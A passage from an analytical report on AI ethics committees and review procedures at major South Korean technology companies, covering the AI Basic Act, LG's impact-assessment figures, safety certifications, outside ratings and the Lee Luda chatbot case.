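| Kakao | AI & Technology Ethics Subcommittee; began as the Technology Ethics Committee, July 2022 | Kim Se-woong (July 2026) | Technology executives in 2022, current members unconfirmed; seven outside advisers since June 2026 | Unconfirmed |
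| KT | Responsible AI Center, April 2024 | Bae Soon-min until about March 2026; successor unconfirmed | KT staff; outside advisory committee, no public list of names | Board's ESG Committee on important matters (2025) |
| LG | AI Ethics Committee at LG AI Research; date unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Internal executives only (February 2026) | Makes the final decision itself |
| Samsung | AI Governance Council; date unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Company departments; no outsiders mentioned (June 2026) | AI Strategy Committee, chaired by the chief executive |
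| SK Telecom | AI governance under the chief privacy officer; committee unconfirmed | Cha Ho-beom (October 2026) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Naver | AI Safety Center; date unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| NCSOFT | ESG committee, March 2021, with AI ethics as one theme | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

### Article 28 of the AI Basic Act

South Korean law has dealt with company ethics committees since the AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 28 of the current version (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026) is headed "Establishment of private-sector self-regulatory AI ethics committees". The committees are meant to help organisations follow the national AI ethics principles, the subject of the preceding article. In health care, their work would overlap with that of the institutional review boards that already examine research on people.

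The committees are voluntary. According to the introduction to *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the law "encourages" companies to create them. *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, by the law firm DLA Piper, similarly describes a legal basis for autonomous committees in the private sector.

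Neither description makes clear whether a company that chooses to have a committee must include outsiders, or exactly what work the committee must do. The word "self-regulatory" suggests that companies have a good deal of freedom, but a law can make a committee optional and still set conditions for its membership.

LG's committee and Kakao's subcommittee look closest to what the heading of Article 28 describes, because each is a standing group that a company created to apply its own AI principles. Samsung's council is similar. KT's Responsible AI Center is a department with committees attached, and SK Telecom's chief privacy officer is one person, so either company might need a new body to use the article. Naver's centre and NCSOFT's ESG committee are harder to classify. If the law required an outside member, LG's committee would not qualify, and Kakao's subcommittee might not either, since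 its seven experts sit on a separate panel.

Most of these arrangements predate the Act, but it may have helped bring outsiders into Kakao, which cited the law as one of its reasons for appointing the panel in 2026.

### Insiders or outsiders?

Insiders can act more quickly than outside advisers. Scatter Lab kept Luda online for nearly two weeks after the first public evidence of abuse. An executive with authority over the service could have switched it off that evening, while advisers who met every month or two could have done little. Insiders also know what data a system uses and which engineer to ask, while outside advisers mostly rely on what the company tells them.

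KT is the best example of an insider with power, at least on paper. GSMA's *Executive Sponsorship* credits Bae, its chief responsible AI officer, with "genuine AI decision-making authority", and every AI system had to pass a review before launch. The GSMA works with KT, so its praise is not neutral. The paper also gives little indication of how Bae would have used that authority against a product that KT badly wanted.

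Bae had a conflict of interest because she was responsible for checking AI work across KT while directing its AI Future Lab, which had AI work of its own to promote. Lee Chae-young had the same conflict at Kakao in 2022, as both head of technology and chair of the ethics committee. Bae's authority also depended on her job, which in turn depended on the chief executive. Soon after KT changed its chief executive, Bae, its best-known voice on AI ethics, was gone. There is no evidence that KT removed her for objecting to anything, but a company could use a reorganisation to get rid of a difficult ethics officer.

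The main argument for including outsiders is that they notice different things. In a separate article on KT, the GSMA warns that internal teams can develop "blind spots" about harms they no longer see because they are used to the industry's habits. Luda's development team did not foresee what male users would do with the persona, even though most of the team were women, by Scatter Lab's account. Someone from a children's charity would probably have started from the fact that the product was aimed at teenagers. Kakao now has an adviser from UNICEF who can raise that sort of concern.

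The government takes a similar view in the preamble to the national AI ethics principles of August 2026, where the joint ministries argue that no single party can solve the problems of AI alone and call for broad participation by society. They are referring to the country as a whole, so this is unlikely to be a rule about who sits on company committees.

Outside advisers are less independent than they sound, because the company picks them and decides what to show them. The company can also ignore their advice. The advisers at Kakao and KT can resign or complain in public, but they can't stop a launch. They are therefore a poor substitute for an executive with a veto, though a company can have both.

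Outside directors are one way to combine independence with a vote. They sit on the board without being employees, and the board can overrule management. Kim Yeong-jun, a Korea University professor who became an independent director of Kakao in March 2026, was chairing its ESG committee in August. KT already sends important AI matters to its own board's ESG Committee. But directors have many other subjects to cover, and they hear about AI mainly from the managers they are supposed to supervise. Either company could easily let the outside advisers report to the directors without going through management first.

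## What can the ethics bodies do, and is there evidence that they work?

Executives at KT, LG and Samsung have formal authority to stop an AI product, but none of the seven companies appears to have publicly described a case in which its ethics body refused or delayed a launch. The evidence is better for smaller changes, mainly to training data, and most of it comes from LG.

### LG's impact assessment

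An AI ethical impact assessment is a structured review of a project that lists its possible harms, assigns remedies and checks whether staff carried them out. LG AI Research ran a pilot in 2022 and 2023 and has assessed all its AI projects since 2024, according to LG AI Research's *Responsible AI*. The assessment has five stages:

1. A survey of the project's characteristics gives a first estimate of its risk.
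2. The team turns its concerns into specific risk scenarios about the data, the model, the system or the people affected.
3. The team works out a remedy for each risk.
4. Each remedy gets a priority from P0 (highest) to P3 (optional), a person responsible and a deadline.
5. At the end of the project, reviewers record each remedy as implemented or not implemented.

A process like LG's could have helped Scatter Lab. LG's examples of second-stage risks include misuse by users, poorly defined end users and harm to other people, and Luda had all three problems. But the fourth stage would still have let Scatter Lab mark Luda's persona as P3 and proceed.

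In 2025 LG AI Research assessed about 60 projects and found 219 potential risks. It publishes only percentages, but the whole numbers in the last column match them exactly.

| Type of risk | Share of all risks | Remedies implemented | Implied number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 60% | 85.5% | 112 of 131 |
| System | 18% | 77.5% | 31 of 40 |
| Model | 13% | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Stakeholders | 9% | 70% | 14 of 20 |
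| Total | 100% | 82.2% | 180 of 219 |

The most common concern was training data that did not represent the people or situations the AI would encounter (19% of all risks). Unclear responsibility for developing, running and maintaining a model accounted for 14%, up from 8% in 2024. LG attributes the increase to more work with outside partners. Copyright and poor data preparation accounted for 13% each. In response, researchers added real users' queries to training sets, checked the copyright of individual datasets and had labels cross-checked.

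The completion rate rose from 81% in 2024 to 82% in 2025, but a difference of fewer than three remedies is weak evidence of progress. LG says the 39 unfinished remedies are outstanding mainly because the project was postponed, the remedy moved to the next phase, or the team planned it for a continuing or follow-up project. It has linked all 39 to future work. It does not give their priorities, though, and a single unfinished P0 would matter much more than 39 optional improvements. Since the check comes at the end, a team can apparently finish a project with remedies outstanding.

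The number of risks is also hard to interpret. LG found slightly more risks per project in 2025 than in 2024, when it found 229 in more than 70 projects. The projects may have become riskier, or the reviewers may have become more careful. From 2026, LG plans to base the assessment on each project's level of risk, partly to match the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act.

LG U+, the LG group's telecoms company, has a clearer review before launch. The company uses a questionnaire to rate a service's risk as high, medium or low, the business department completes a 40-item checklist, and testers attack the system to find weaknesses. The company then approves the service or asks for fixes. As of February 2026, its own ethics committee, which is supposed to make the final decisions, had not started work.

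### Procedures at the other companies

Naver introduced CHEC (Consultation on Human-Centered AI's Ethical Considerations) in November 2022 to apply its principles while developing services. The company describes one service, CLOVA CareCall, in detail in *AI for people* on Futurium, a European Commission website. CareCall phones older people who live alone, and in 2023 it served about 15,000 households. Naver did not give the AI caller a set gender or age, and it asked for separate consent to process health information. These are almost exactly the precautions that Scatter Lab failed to take. But CareCall was already phoning people during the pandemic, before CHEC existed, and Naver does not identify any change that resulted from a consultation.

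Naver chose to have local officials tell people at the start that CareCall is an AI, and to have the system explain this afterwards only "when necessary". This might have troubled a stricter reviewer, because a lonely or forgetful person could easily forget that they are talking to an AI.

CHEC is a consultation, and Naver's description of it doesn't mention a veto. Naver's AI Safety Framework, announced in June 2024 for its most capable models, goes further. It covers misuse and loss of human control, and it provides for holding back a high-risk system until Naver has added safeguards. It is unconfirmed whether Naver has ever held one back.

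Kakao's implementation checklist matches controls to a service's features and risks. At the design stage, staff decide what data and permissions an AI agent needs and where a person must supervise it, and the agent is tested against these limits before launch. Park Seo-rin reports that Kakao records whether teams follow its ethics policy and shares this information with outside bodies. This is promising because those bodies could notice a skipped check, but their names and powers are unconfirmed. The checklist is too new to have a track record.

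SK Telecom published a report on its AI governance principles, responsibilities and results on 26 October 2026. Its staff check for risks throughout a service's life and consider privacy from the planning stage. The company has also extended its certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. According to Park Soo-hyung, the certificate covered AI services for customers in 2024, and auditors added the management of internal AI agents in October 2026. It is unconfirmed whether Cha Ho-beom, the executive in charge, can block a launch.

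KT evaluates the safety of its models and also runs SafetyGuard, a filter that blocks harmful responses in real time. Such a filter addresses the problem with Luda more directly than a review on paper, because it acts on the chatbot's replies. KT said in July 2026 that it was applying its safety policies to its Genie TV agent, Asia Economy reported.

Samsung's safety diagnosis for generative AI checks for leaks of personal information, harmful content, bias, dangerous information and ways to make a model malfunction. A "red team" of testers attacks the systems, and developers use a checklist to find biased data, which Samsung says it discards. Samsung has not published how often it discards data or what the diagnosis found.

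| Company | Main procedure | Who could stop a launch? |
|---|---|---|
| LG | Five-stage impact assessment | LG AI Research's ethics committee, for its own projects |
| Naver | CHEC; AI Safety Framework | Framework provides for holding systems back; decision-maker unconfirmed |
| Kakao | Implementation checklist, in final review in October 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| SK Telecom | Risk checks throughout a service's life | Unconfirmed |
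| KT | Safety evaluation and review before launch | Management |
| Samsung | Safety diagnosis and red team | Committee under the chief executive |
| NCSOFT | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The closest thing to a documented refusal concerns data. LG AI Research used EXAONE Nexus, an AI agent that traces where datasets come from, to examine 2,852 open datasets whose licences seemed to allow commercial use. It found that LG could use only 605 (21%) for commercial AI training. The others contained material taken from the web without permission, or output from AI tools whose terms forbid using it to build a competitor. LG says it filters out such risks. Nexus traced sources correctly 81% of the time, compared with 64% for human lawyers, but lawyers still make the final decision.

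This does restrain developers, but LG also had a strong commercial reason for it, since using the wrong dataset could get the company sued. LG would probably have done much of this without an ethics charter.

The lack of refused launches does not prove that the committees are useless. Companies rarely announce abandoned products, and a team that gets good advice early may drop a bad idea before planning a launch. But LG already publishes how many remedies its teams complete, and it could also publish how many projects it stopped, without naming them.

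### Who produced the evidence?

LG's best-known safety result is the 96.1% that its K-EXAONE model scored on KGC-SAFETY. LG built this test itself, though it calls the test "independent validation". The company drew up a list of 226 risks, wrote at least ten test items for each, and used the same list to find weaknesses in its models and train them to respond better, so a high score is to be expected. Among the other open-weight models that LG tested, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 92.5%, DeepSeek-V3.2 73.0% and Qwen3-235B 66.2%. OpenAI's result is arguably more impressive than LG's, because OpenAI did not train its model around LG's list.

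The test is still useful because many of its items concern Korean history, law and social conflicts that foreign tests may overlook, and LG can use it to check whether a new model is worse than the last. If all 2,260 items count equally, K-EXAONE gave about 88 inappropriate responses, which LG can study and fix. But the score can't show how the model behaves with real users, or whether the ethics committee contributed to the result.

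LG AI Research became an authorised assessor for the IEEE, an international engineering association, in 2024. It then assessed ThinQ ON, a home hub made by its sister company LG Electronics, for accountability, privacy, transparency and algorithmic bias, and the hub became the first AI product to receive the IEEE's ethics certificate. IEEE SA's *LG AI Research's 2025 Ethical Priorities* describes a separate, multi-stage review by the IEEE's standards body, so LG did not certify the product alone. Those reviewers could have caught a poor assessment, but they apparently relied at least partly on documents that LG supplied. An assessor from outside the LG group would have been more convincing.

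KT's SafetyGuard filter had an F1 score of 97 on a Korean ethics test, Digital Today reported. F1 combines the share of harmful responses a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. KT put the filter on Hugging Face, a public site for AI models, in September 2025, so outsiders can repeat the test. KT's Mideum K 2.0 Base was the first model to obtain version 2.0 of an AI reliability certificate from the Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards body. KT also received the top grade from the GSMA in 2025, but that is weaker evidence because the GSMA is KT's own trade association.

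Outside auditors issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Samsung's home appliance business got one in 2023, and LG U+ got one for all its AI services in June 2025. The auditors check whether a company has a proper system for managing AI, but a company could follow such a system and still decide to launch a chatbot like Luda.

### Outside ratings

In its 2025 index, Ranking Digital Rights, a group that assesses technology companies on human rights, gave Kakao 44% and Samsung 28%. Kakao tied with Apple for fourth place among 14 companies, and Samsung came 12th. The researchers examined policies on corporate governance, freedom of expression and privacy across 43 services, according to the group's *Executive Summary* (2025). They counted only policies in force on 1 August 2024, so the scores don't reflect later changes.

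Samsung's case shows that a company's practice can fall far short of its charter. Ranking Digital Rights' *Samsung Electronics Co., Ltd* found that Samsung was the only company to base its AI principles unambiguously on international human rights standards. But the researchers found no operational policies for its algorithms, and no evidence that it checked for human rights harms beyond a review of data privacy. They did not test Samsung's AI, and the only service they evaluated was its version of Android.

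In 2022 the group demanded that technology companies assess the human rights effects of their algorithms. Kakao (2022) replied to the group's scorecard that year by pointing to its new committee of subsidiaries' technology chiefs and promising to keep developing its digital rights policies, including on the issues the group had raised.

The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks companies on social goals, rates Samsung more favorably. Its *Digital Inclusion Benchmark* for 2026 places Samsung and SK Telecom joint sixth among 200 companies, each with 58.8 out of 100. SK Telecom's score was 57.1 when Digital Today first reported it. Most of the benchmark covers subjects other than AI ethics, including internet access, digital skills, taxes and working conditions. Ethical AI is one part of the "innovation" category, in which Samsung scored 68.9 and SK Telecom 56.7. Naver's score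 of 33.0, in the Alliance's *NAVER*, dates from 2021 and is too old to be much use in judging CHEC.

World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025) counted AI ethics committees or similar structures at 41 companies in 2024, up from 19 a year earlier, but found that details of how companies carried out their principles "remain elusive". Only 24 of the 200 companies met the benchmark's expectations on AI governance, and few of the 200 named who oversees AI risks or explained how they apply their principles. South Korea's companies are fairly typical in this.

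Both organisations mostly rate what companies disclose, and the benchmark counts only disclosures in English. A company can therefore raise its score by publishing more, without changing its products. Publishing more still has some value, because outsiders can't check a procedure they don't know exists.

LG's impact assessment can be judged against the benchmark's standard. According to Wikirate, a site that publishes the benchmark's data and methods, a company must describe what it assessed, who might be affected and which human rights are at risk. It must also consult those people and keep monitoring the effects. The World Benchmarking Alliance found no evidence of comprehensive assessments at any of the 200 companies. LG's assessment is more systematic than anything the other six companies have published, but LG reports only totals and a few examples and does not mention consulting anyone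 outside the company.

### Voluntary ethics and binding law

Critics of self-regulation argue that ethics work lets companies look responsible while avoiding enforceable duties. The government's national AI ethics principles of August 2026 drew a similar complaint. The science ministry published a first draft in May, received 116 written comments, and added a separate principle on accountability in response (Choi, 2026, *Science Ministry Revises AI Ethics Principles After Six Years*). It held a public debate on the second draft on 14 August.

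Kim Mi-jung of ZDNet Korea reported that civil society groups at the debate wanted rights for the people AI affects. Lee Ji-eun of People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, a campaign group, argued that people should be told when AI affects them, take part in decisions and be able to object if it harms them. She also called for independent, objective auditing inside companies. Hong Yoon-hee of Muui, a disability organisation, objected that "inclusiveness" could sound like a favour to minorities, and proposed making accessibility an explicit principle. Yoon Myung, from a consumer group, warned against stopping at a declaration.

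Industry representatives mainly wanted help using the principles. Kim Kyung-hoon, who leads AI safety at Kakao, welcomed a national standard that companies could check their own rules against, but he urged caution about disclosing training data because this could affect copyright and trade secrets. Kim Hyun-joo of the Korea AI and Software Industry Association said small companies can rarely afford ethics staff and mostly ask whether the rules apply to their service, so she proposed a detailed guide and an online advice service.

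These demands don't necessarily conflict. A small company needs to know how to handle a complaint, and the person complaining needs the company to have a procedure. The disagreement is about what happens when the company ignores the complaint. Lee Jin-su, a ministry official, described the principles as "soft" norms, distinct from law.

A meeting of science ministers adopted the final version of the AI Ethics Principles, which the ministry announced on 24 August (Jeong, 2026, *Government Establishes 'AI Ethics Principles'*). The principles are based on Article 27 of the AI Basic Act, but the joint ministries state that the principles are not legally binding and do not replace legislation. They are intended as the basis for more detailed standards in each field. The government also plans a guide with examples and self-checklists for companies.

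The national principle on privacy addresses the main issue in the Lee Luda case better than most company charters do. It calls for processing personal information only for specified purposes and within the necessary scope, according to *Korea sets national principles for AI ethics* (Lee, 2026). Scatter Lab broke a law that already required this. Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs an AI policy centre at Gachon University, noted that nobody faces sanctions for ignoring the new principles. He thinks they will matter only if companies turn them into concrete codes for particular services.

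The main argument for voluntary ethics work is that it can adapt faster than legislation, and there is some evidence for this. The AI Basic Act took effect five years after Luda's suspension, while SK Telecom and Kakao wrote rules for AI agents within months of needing them. Ethics work can also prepare a company for the law. LG Electronics, for example, has added checks on risk, data and advertising to its mandatory development process, partly to comply with regulation in several countries. But the PIPC also acted quickly under existing law in the Lee Luda case. It penalised Scatter Lab less than four months after opening its investigation, while most of the seven companies took longer than that to produce a charter.

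Nor did the charters keep South Korea from passing a general AI law. Sangchul Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, sets out duties that bind companies whatever their ethics committees decide:

- Article 31 requires them to disclose the use of AI and label synthetic content.
- Articles 33 to 35 cover "high-impact" AI, including operators' duties and impact assessments.
- Separate rules deal with the safety of the most advanced models.

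The science ministry has since softened the Act through its implementing rules. Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, explains that the Act aimed to protect "affected persons" from the companies that develop and use AI. The rules shifted the protection towards "users", who can be businesses. If an employer uses AI to choose staff, the employer may count as the user, while the rejected applicant is the affected person. Park attributes the change to pressure for lighter regulation and the government's ambition to make South Korea a leading AI power. He does not blame company ethics programmes, so the change is poor evidence that voluntary work replaced the law. A presidential council has asked for amendments to correct the problem.

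The Act would probably not have prevented Luda's hateful replies. Scatter Lab never hid that Luda was an AI, and a chatbot for casual conversation is unlikely to count as high-impact. Companies still have to rely mostly on their own testing, filters and reviewers to prevent such replies.
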